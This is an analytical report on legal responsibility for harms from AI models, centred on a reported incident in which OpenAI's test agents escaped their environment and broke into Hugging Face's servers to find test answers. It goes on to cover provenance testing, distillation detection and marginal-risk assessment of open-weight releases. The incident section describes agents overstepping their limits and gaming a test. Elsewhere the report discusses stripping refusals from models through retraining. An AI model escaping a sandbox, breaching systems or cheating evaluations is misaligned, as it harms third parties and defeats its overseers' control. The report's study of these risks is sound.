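Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing open-weight models. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a system of AI agents had broken into its servers over a weekend. The company's own analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the timeline in hours. They ran on an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked the attack commands that the company needed to submit. Despite this detailed record, Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

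Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced refusals. The models had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection through ordinary investigation, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. In *Now we have a timeline of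 the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that his favourite detail was that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

Nobody recognised the model by its behaviour. Once OpenAI knew its models were involved, it used its records to work out what each one had done. The unreleased model carried out the main break-in, while agents running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of its exploits and read some protected data. If the models had come from different companies, a court would need this breakdown to divide the damages, and the victim could not have supplied it.

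Even with all its records, OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until a week after the break-in ended. On 27 June its staff had traced suspicious scanning of the research network to the same test programme and advised that the test did not need to stop.

Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, observed that there were no practical obstacles to a lawsuit, partly because "the defendant has identified itself". A criminal would not identify himself, and if he were running an open-weight model, its developer could not identify him either. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts such models with Claude. Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development and banned their accounts.

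Suppose a criminal had attacked Hugging Face with a downloaded copy of Company A's model. He would probably have left similar traces, such as stolen credentials and rented accounts, which might have led the police to him. If they had seized his computer, they would have had the weights. But Company A would not have been alerted, and if the police never found him, the developer would probably have remained unknown too. Ramakrishnan feared that open release would give developers this advantage of anonymity. The police would have had many models to consider, since CBS News found more than 8,000 on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models with their refusals removed.

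### Testing a suspect model

Investigators who can query a suspect model can test whether it derives from another model, because a derivative tends to respond like its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that uses this similarity and does not require the weights.

The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token (a word or part of a word). Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the tester also compares the suspect with control models that are not its ancestors. The test indicates descent only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

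The researchers tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the real derivations, and 90 to 95 per cent of the derivations it reported were real. When the researchers specified which parent to check for, the test produced almost no false positives, though it missed about as many real derivations. The families suing Company A would be in this easier position because they would already have a particular developer in mind.

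The test's reliability depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls, picked at random from the more varied of two collections, fewer than 10 per cent of the derivations it reported were real. Two coding models built independently will agree more with each other than with general models, so a tester who uses general models as controls may mistake a shared speciality for descent. Company A's expert witness would check for this mistake first. More prompts helped the test find more of the real derivatives, but also made it pick up resemblances unrelated to descent.

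Nikolić and colleagues warn that the test may fail after heavy retraining or deliberate disguise, but they did not measure how badly. Their largest models had 4 billion parameters, less than a third the size of the Llama model behind ChatBIT.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a way to put a firm limit on false accusations. Models memorize examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random and specific to one training run. If a suspect model predicts the later examples in Company A's run better than the earlier ones, the result is unlikely to be chance, even if the suspect model's developer used very similar data, and the researchers could calculate exactly how unlikely.

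They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of a pattern that strong arising by chance was around one in 100 million or less. Descent was hardest to prove for models that had lost ability. Three of the weakest results came from small models that further training had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The effect is tiny, so the tester has to run a lot of text through the suspect model, up to 5 million tokens for one family of models.

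The test also turned up a mistake in the documentation for Pythia 2.8B deduped, a model researchers often use to study training. The documentation describes a dataset with the duplicates removed, but the evidence strongly suggests that the model's makers trained it on the version with the duplicates left in. A builder's own statement, like the one in the ChatBIT paper, is good evidence of where a model came from, but it can be wrong.

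The test's main drawback in a lawsuit is that only someone who knows the training order can run it, which usually means the developer. A developer has good reason to run it to enforce a licence, but not when the result could make it the defendant. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result. A court could require a similar disclosure if the developer still had the records.

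### When only the text survives

If the attacker disappears along with his computer, investigators have only the text the model wrote. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods of identifying a model from its text alone, and both worked much less well than querying the model.

One method counts phrases that the text shares with each stretch of the training data. It needed several hundred thousand tokens even for an unmodified model, and the evidence weakened with further training. With 19 million tokens, the typical probability of a chance match was about 0.0003 for the original model and between 0.04 and 0.09 after 10 to 30 per cent more training. After 43 per cent more, it was 0.29, which is no evidence of a match.

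The other method retrains the last part of the model several times with the data in a different order, and checks whether the text fits the original better than the retrained copies. It can work on a few hundred tokens. In trials with a 7-billion-parameter model and 640 tokens of text, the probability that the match arose by chance was typically about 0.001, but in a quarter of the trials it was above 0.06. Even the typical figure is weaker evidence when there are many suspects, because an investigator who accepted that figure as a match and checked thirty developers would have about a 4 per cent chance of wrongly accusing at least one.

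That trial involved no fine-tuning. In experiments on tiny models that write children's stories, the method stopped working after fine-tuning on a number of documents equal to 1 per cent of the original training set. ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogues are probably far below that share of Llama's training data. A hobbyist who only removes a model's refusals would probably use even less, so the modified copy might still be traceable. But results from such tiny models may not hold for a model that can attack a water system.

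The Hugging Face log would have been a hard test case. Its length would have helped, but it recorded an attacker's actions rather than ordinary prose, and the phrase-counting method did badly on text with little variety. Hugging Face couldn't have run either method, because it had neither OpenAI's models nor OpenAI's training data.

### Fingerprints and family trees

Before release, a developer can make a model easier to trace by training it to give an odd reply to a secret trigger or to leave a pattern in its output, then checking suspect models for the same quirk. Kuditipudi and colleagues object that this means altering the model, and that such a fingerprint is useless when investigators have only text. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the text itself, are unreliable for open-weight models because users generate the text themselves and can leave the watermark out. Some developers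 build the pattern into the weights instead, but other researchers have found that fine-tuning often destroys it.

Nikolić and colleagues add that most of these ownership schemes have no guaranteed level of confidence. That is a serious weakness in court, where the other side will ask how often the method identifies the wrong company. Plaintiffs could also use a fingerprint as evidence against the developer who planted it, so developers worried about liability have a reason not to plant one.

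Popular open models have derivatives of derivatives, and a court may need to know who in the chain removed the safeguards. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers the chain without using weights. A fine-tuned model retains traces of its parent's training examples, as do later models made from it. These traces make it possible to rebuild the family tree, including the intermediate models. The paper tests two versions of the method on 25 trees, and one recovered the history better than every alternative in the comparison.

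Investigators who have the weights can compare them directly. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an earlier method that did this very well, but it was tested on a collection of models built for the task. The paper introduces a more demanding collection, made up of image models rather than language models. Another approach requires the fine-tuning data, but as *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) points out, a malicious publisher is unlikely to hand that over.

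### Detecting distillation

A distilled model is trained on its teacher's answers and does not copy the teacher's weights, so investigators have no copied file to find. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) could seldom identify the teacher from the student alone. Students often predicted another model's answers better than their teacher's, perhaps because some answers are easy for any model to predict.

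They did much better after adding an earlier version of the student for comparison. For each possible teacher, they measured how much more predictable its answers were to the later version than to the earlier one, and took the teacher with the largest increase as the likely source. They trained 24 small students themselves, so they knew the right answers, and kept the 19 that had improved. Choosing among four possible teachers, the method was right essentially every time. The plain comparison had picked the correct teacher for only about 29 per cent of one model's students, and for none of the other two models' students.

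The test conditions were favourable, since each student had one teacher, at the last stage of its training, and the researchers had a suitable earlier version. Real models may learn from several teachers at different stages, and the researchers acknowledge that today's models are already heavily entangled with one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in catching people who distil its models.

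*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents another detector, which needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, while *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) presents one that queries both models. None of these detectors would help trace the use of a published training method, because someone who applies the method to their own data doesn't copy the developer's weights or its model's answers.

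### Proving that the descent mattered

Even if the families prove that the file on the attacker's laptop descends from Company A's weights, they still have to show that he used that file in the attack, since he may have had several models. They also have to show that what the file inherited from Company A helped cause the deaths.

The tests of descent can't show that because they measure general resemblance, often on random prompts. A model can closely resemble its parent in ordinary language even if a dangerous skill came from someone else's work. Answering the causal question takes something like the side-by-side hacking test of the hobbyist's copy and the original, and investigators need a working copy of the derivative to run it. With only a text match, the families couldn't establish the cause.

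Heavy retraining makes it harder to prove which model another was built from, and it often weakens the case against the original developer too. If a model has changed so much that no test can reveal its origin, much of its ability may well come from whoever retrained it. But someone could also disguise a model without teaching it anything, and its dangerous skill would still come from the original developer. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the original developer contributed little.

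In the Hugging Face case, nobody disputes whose models carried out the intrusion, but the models were only part of the cause. OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible test tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages between agents that drew other agents off course. The agents also needed a flaw in other people's software to get out. OpenAI had set up the test and reduced the refusals itself, so it could not blame anyone else for those causes. A developer whose weights a stranger had downloaded would blame the stranger's setup for all of them.

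ChatBIT raises the same difficulty even though its descent from Llama is unusually well documented. If it ever contributed to a death, Meta would say that the military dialogues caused the harm and that another open model would have worked just as well as a base. The victims would reply that 100,000 dialogues are useless without a capable model to train on them. To settle the argument, somebody would have to fine-tune a rival model on the same dialogues and see how much worse it performed, which would measure marginal risk after the fact.

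## How much a release adds to the risk: OpenAI's gpt-oss

A developer can also compare its model with rivals before release, while it can still change its plans. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models whose weights it released on 5 August. Its researchers asked how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model, and how much more it would help that attacker than the models already available. The second question is about marginal risk, and other researchers had published a framework for assessing it the year before.

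### Comparing with a world without the release

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a December 2023 policy brief in which researchers, several of them at Stanford and Princeton, urged people to judge open models against closed models or older technology. Two months after the brief, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned that advice into six steps in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapting them from threat analysis in computer security. Because people can find accurate information about pandemic pathogens on the internet as well as get it from an open model, a study that tests only the model can't show that it made anyone more dangerous.

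An analyst starts by describing a specific threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples. In one, attackers ranging from lone hackers to governments use AI to find security holes in software. In the other, people make fake sexual images of someone, often a public figure or someone they know, without that person's consent.

The next two steps describe the risks and defences that exist without open models. Hackers already had automated tools for finding security holes, and people already faked images with Photoshop and simpler AI tools. One Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. As for defences, many companies pay outsiders who report security holes, and social media platforms can take down fake images.

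The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. For security holes, the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. For fake images they had plenty of evidence, because people had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, and others with no technical skill could then use those models. The analyst then asks how easily society could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use the same models to search their own code for security holes, but nobody can withdraw an image model that runs on a phone. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

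Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding security holes and considerable for fake images. Their judgment about security holes relied on an assumption, stated in the last step, that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically as models improved. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024 but is much less safe now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face.

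They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete, so none of those six studies could show by itself that open models had added to the risk. They acknowledged that this doesn't make the studies wrong.

How much risk a release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical comparisons, such as with the same model offered only through an interface, though they warn against assuming that an interface is safe. A court would probably care most about the comparison with the interface version. Company A would rather compare its model with rival open models, because that usually makes the release look less risky.

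Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete way to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Playing the attacker

Other developers had assessed open models by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates are weak evidence of risk when anyone can retrain the model, so OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b and reported the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

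The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good equipment and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of the model further to stop it refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and gave them tools such as a web browser. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because they thought gpt-oss was too far from a dangerous level for modest retraining to matter.

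They then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High", a level of danger defined in its safety rules. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" towards making a known biological threat. If the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, it was presumably below High as well. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three Chinese open models that attackers could already download.

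In biology, the retrained model did very well on written questions and beat the expert baseline on one set of them. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training for that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

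Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. The retrained model scored slightly higher on professional-level contest problems, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and dropping good ideas too early, much more than from gaps in hacking knowledge.

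The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level contest problems. They thought a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for security holes, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues thought releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They say the results contributed to the decision to release it.

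### Two rivals that arrived during the test

OpenAI at first mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through the testing. The retrained gpt-oss had generally beaten DeepSeek R1 in SecureBio's assessment, but the two newer models were competitive with it on OpenAI's own biology tests. The conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the frontier therefore rested partly on models released less than a month before gpt-oss, and the same weights released in June would have had a larger marginal risk.

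Later data support the company's view of how gpt-oss compared with its rivals in general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. In its May 2026 figures, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and Qwen 3 Thinking, released eleven days before it, scores about 146, with overlapping margins of error. The index doesn't measure ability in dangerous biology.

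### The outside reviewers

Three outside parties reviewed the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They read an early draft and had an hour-long session with the researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked urgent. In response, it built a new test from laboratory procedures not published online, so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

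OpenAI declined three urgent requests. One reviewer wanted better supporting software in all the tests, but the company expected little gain. Another wanted to drop a test of laboratory procedures as a poor proxy for real work, but OpenAI thought this would leave a large gap. The third was to measure what an attacker could do by using a closed model for most of a task and an open one wherever the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless questions in most of its biology tests, so the experiment would reveal little about malicious tasks.

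That reply is correct about those particular tests, but the request was a good one. An attacker can use more than one model, so an open model that is mediocre overall could still add a lot of risk if it does the few steps that a better closed model refuses. Comparing the two models' average scores can't detect this.

METR (2025) published its own account of the review. Its reviewers checked only the method and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI limited them to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The review took place under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's post. METR says its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to how the published paper differed from the draft.

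METR was least satisfied with the definition of High. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed its biology thresholds in advance but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model is from OpenAI's limit. OpenAI counts 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to 8.

Still, a jury could use OpenAI's exercise as a standard for judging any developer that posts capable weights without trying something similar.

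### What the design could not show

OpenAI's attacker may have been too weak. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not try adding back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. They had some reason to think the filter mattered little, since o4-mini, a closed model trained without the same reduction in biology data, did no better than gpt-oss on biology once the two models had similar general ability.

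METR noted a different limit, that OpenAI did not ask it to consider what would happen if someone with more resources improved the model first. The test would not cover a case where a biology start-up heavily retrained gpt-oss for legitimate purposes and posted the result, and an attacker then used it. This is the same kind of chain as Company A, the hobbyist and the attacker, with a more capable company in place of the hobbyist.

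OpenAI did not retrain the rival models, so it compared the worst case for its own model with the ordinary versions of the others. This probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was.

The tests also covered only part of Kapoor and colleagues' framework. OpenAI defined its attacker carefully and compared the models in detail, but it treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk. It did not estimate how well existing defences would work, how quickly defenders could improve them, or how likely anybody was to use the model to cause a catastrophe, with or without the retraining. A model that scores four points higher on a virology test may make an attack slightly more likely or may make no difference.

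All of this describes the risk at the time of release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison made then doesn't settle how much harm the model could do later, because better reasoning makes misuse more practical and further fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards. It proposes a set of triggers for evaluating the model again. A new evaluation can warn defenders and change what the developer does next time, but the developer can't recall the weights.

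### Many small steps

Wallace and colleagues themselves raise an objection to relying on marginal risk. If every developer compares its model only with the latest open ones, a series of releases could make open models very dangerous even if no single release added much risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve developers in turn each release a model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. Each can correctly say that its own contribution was small, but together they have added 0.6 points.

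Developers could answer this by comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available at the start of 2024. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows this because it doesn't prescribe a particular baseline. A fixed baseline would show how the risk had built up, but it would also attribute all twelve steps to the developer with the latest release.

Another answer is an absolute limit, which Wallace and colleagues recommend using alongside marginal risk. A developer with such a limit refuses to release any model above a certain level of danger, however little that model adds to the existing risk. OpenAI's limit was High. But the company sets its own limit and keeps the details private, and its competitors don't have to adopt it. Wallace and colleagues also warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High.

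Some people would reply that the increases in risk from successive releases don't simply add up, because defenders improve between releases. The framework's fifth step covers this. The argument is fairly good for software, where companies can use one generation of models to find and fix holes that attackers would have exploited with the next. It is weaker for biological weapons, because people can't be patched the way software can.

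The reply that developers probably find most persuasive is that someone else would release a similar model anyway. That may well be true for each developer, but if they all rely on it, the total risk rises and, by that reasoning, nobody has caused the rise. Two developers who post equivalent models in the same week can each say that withholding theirs would have changed nothing, so marginal risk can't by itself divide a harm among its contributors. Marginal risk seems the right measure for a company deciding about one release, but the industry also needs some limit on the total.

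### How soon an equivalent appears

The claim that somebody else would have released a similar model is partly about timing, and Epoch AI has measured how far open models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the best open model available and the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and would be six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

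Epoch AI gives two reasons why these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones. The leading closed labs also don't always release their best models, and the index can only include models with enough public results. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

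The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

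AISI treats its longer simulations as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. They also had no active defenders, unlike a well-protected real network. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try hard to get the best out of them. The open models cost less to run. One long attempt cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model was also less capable. Price affects marginal risk because an attacker with a fixed budget can make far more attempts with a cheaper model.

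The institute warns that its results don't support inferences about other capabilities. The lag in hacking doesn't directly show how soon an open model would match a closed one in biology. The institute adds that the results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Later evidence suggests this caution was sensible. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months, based on a newer model, GLM-5.3.

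These lags apply directly to a developer considering whether to release the weights of one of the best closed models. Without that release, the world would wait an estimated four to seven months for an open equivalent. The lags matter less for gpt-oss, because OpenAI's researchers found that an existing open model already came close to the released version on most of the biology tests. Company A is closer to the first developer's position if its model is among the best at finding security holes.

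The lag may also depend on earlier releases. If other developers catch up partly by reading Company A's paper or distilling its model, they would have taken longer without that help. A company that published a method therefore can't fairly cite how quickly others copied it as proof that they would have developed it anyway.

### An invented calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Company A's release raises the annual chance of a harm costing $1 trillion from 1.0 per cent to 1.3 per cent. If another developer would have posted an equivalent model four months later, the release adds that 0.3 percentage points a year for only a third of a year, or 0.1 points in total. The added expected harm is 0.1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion.

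If nobody would have posted an equivalent for ten years, the extra risk lasts for all ten and adds about 3 points, or $30 billion. (If the harm can happen only once, the figure is nearer 2.7 points, because some of the attacks would have happened without the release.) The same weights are thirty times as costly in this case because nobody else was close to releasing an equivalent.

| Added chance per year | Wait for an equivalent | Total added chance | Expected harm |
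|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 4 months | 0.1 points | $1 billion |
| 0.3 points | 7 months | 0.175 points | $1.75 billion |
| 0.3 points | 10 years | about 3 points | about $30 billion |
| 0.1 points | 4 months | 0.033 points | $0.33 billion |
| 1.0 points | 4 months | 0.33 points | $3.3 billion |

The wait is the only input with much data behind it, but those data cover the average gap between open and closed models. Nobody can observe when an equivalent of a particular model would have appeared if its developer had kept it private. Using the upper end of AISI's range instead of the lower end raises the result by three-quarters.

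The yearly chances are guesses. The starting figure of 1.0 per cent hardly matters, because the calculation uses only the difference between the two rates, but that difference is hard to estimate. OpenAI's test was unusually careful, yet it provides no way to choose between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points. The cost is also a guess, and a court would struggle to agree on a figure for a pandemic before one had happened. The ten-year case also assumes that defences stay as they are, which is unlikely.

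A $5 billion company like the one in Ramakrishnan's example could pay the amount in the first row of the table but not the amount in the third. It would therefore argue that its rivals were close behind and that its model changed little, while the families' expert would argue the opposite. Both could cite the same test scores and easily reach estimates that differ by a factor of ninety.

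## Published methods: the transformer, DeepSeek-R1 and the H5N1 papers

OpenAI could test gpt-oss by attacking it before release because the model already existed. Any harm from a published method depends on models that other people have yet to build, so its publisher can't test for it in the same way. Judging how much of that harm the publisher is responsible for requires tracing how other people used the method.

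### From a translation paper to every chatbot

In June 2017 eight researchers posted *Attention Is All You Need*, which described their work at Google on machine translation. Most translation systems at the time read a sentence one word after another, which made them slow to train. Since 2014 the better ones had also used attention, a calculation of how much each word of the original matters to the next word of the translation. The Google team kept attention and dropped the word-by-word reading. Their design, the transformer, processes all the words of a passage at once during training, so it makes much better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

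OpenAI built its first GPT model on part of the transformer design in June 2018, and Google followed with its language model BERT that October. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are transformers too. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, was one of the eight researchers who introduced the transformer.

The 2017 paper is therefore a but-for cause of almost any harm by a current language model, at least if the harm is defined exactly as it happened. Without the paper, there would have been no Character.AI chatbot of the kind Sewell Setzer used, no Llama for ChatBIT's makers to fine-tune and no OpenAI agents inside Hugging Face's servers.

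Google could answer by describing the harm more broadly. The attention mechanism had already been published, and a month before the transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a translation system that didn't read word by word. Somebody would probably have combined the two ideas within a few years, and people would then have built some sort of chatbots and hacking agents. So the paper seems necessary for these particular events but probably not for events of this kind. The but-for test doesn't specify which description a court should use.

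The choice hardly matters in a negligence case, because nobody in 2017 would have thought it careless to publish a better method of machine translation. But the transformer is a good test of any proposal to make originators pay for a harm merely because their work was necessary for it. Such a rule would make Google pay for part of nearly every harm that language models cause, and nobody proposes to pay Google the same share of the benefits.

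### A recipe withheld, then published

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was the first widely available model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model did better with more of this training and with more time to reason. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

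Even so, competitors now knew that the approach worked and roughly what to try. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published the data, code and weights of Tülu 3, a model trained partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Alibaba and DeepSeek showed early reasoning models the same month.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, and a paper explaining the training. DeepSeek's researchers had applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to the company's own base model, using mathematics and programming problems. One version, trained with no worked examples, raised its score from about 16 to 71 per cent on a difficult American school mathematics competition. Its reasoning was hard to read, so for R1 the researchers first trained the model on a small set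 of clearly written examples. They also described two popular techniques that had failed for them, which saved readers from trying them at the same scale. They used R1's answers to train six smaller models built on Qwen and Llama, and released those too.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a similar training method for its Kimi k1.5 model the same week but did not release the weights. Others were building on R1 within days.

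| Date | Who | What they made | What they took |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Researchers at Berkeley | TinyZero, small models that learned to reason through a number puzzle | DeepSeek's method and Alibaba's weights |
| January 2025 | Hugging Face | Open R1, a project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not published | DeepSeek's method and R1's answers |
| February 2025 | Perplexity, a search company | R1 1776, a copy of R1 retrained to discuss subjects censored in China | R1's weights |
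| February 2025 | Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere | s1, a reasoning model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | Alibaba's weights and the answers of a Google model |

OpenAI's secrecy about the method therefore delayed a public recipe for a model of this quality by about four months. OpenAI may also have contributed to R1 unwillingly, since it said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later told reviewers at *Nature* that it had not trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning examples, though the web pages used to train its base model probably included some AI-written text.

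If somebody sued DeepSeek over a later reasoning model that used R1's method but not its weights, the company would have a strong causation defence. The Allen Institute had published the core idea two months before R1, Moonshot published it in the same week, and Google and OpenAI already had versions working in private. The defence is much weaker for R1's weights, because few if any open models reasoned as well in January 2025, and Perplexity's copy could not have existed without those weights. But other developers released strong open reasoning models within months.

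### The flu papers

Governments have rarely tried to hold back a scientific method once researchers have written it up. The best-known recent attempt concerned H5N1 bird flu. By the end of 2011, fewer than 600 people were confirmed to have been infected, and more than half of them had died, but the virus hardly ever spread between people. That year two teams altered H5N1 viruses so that they passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it spread without contact. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Tokyo put an altered H5N1 gene into the 2009 swine flu virus.

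In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Health officials and other researchers with a good reason would get the full version. The next month 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which lasted a year.

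The plan for partial publication failed largely because nobody had a workable way to decide who would receive the missing details or to stop recipients from passing them on. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, which favoured publishing everything after a delay. At the end of March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

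Supporters of publication argued that people monitoring wild birds needed to know which mutations to look for, and some of those mutations were already circulating. They added that Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September 2011 and that many people had read the manuscripts. Opponents doubted that surveillance was good enough for the information to be useful. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted.

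If it was too late to withhold the details in the H5N1 papers, that was partly because the researchers had circulated them before anyone outside had assessed the risk. A court should be similarly sceptical of an AI laboratory that announces a method at a conference and then argues that it is public knowledge.

The papers' readers also needed a virology laboratory and considerable skill, but what they made would copy itself, like the stolen anthrax.

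### When publishing helps the defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, tried to work out when publishing research helps people prevent misuse more than it helps people attempt it. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2. OpenAI held back the larger versions in February 2019 for fear of mass-produced fake text, and two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model to prove that withholding it was futile. Many of OpenAI's critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find.

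Publishing a software vulnerability usually works well, because the software company can often write a complete fix in weeks and send it to customers over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system in each building. Viruses fall between these cases, since the benefit of publication depends partly on whether anyone can make a vaccine in time.

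Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be hard to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They set aside the general benefits of open science, so their conclusion is only part of an argument about whether to publish.

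Company A's paper on finding security holes resembles more than one of their examples. The holes are in software, where disclosure has the best record. But the operators of a water system may be running old equipment that they can't easily update or switch off, much like a landlord with master-key locks.

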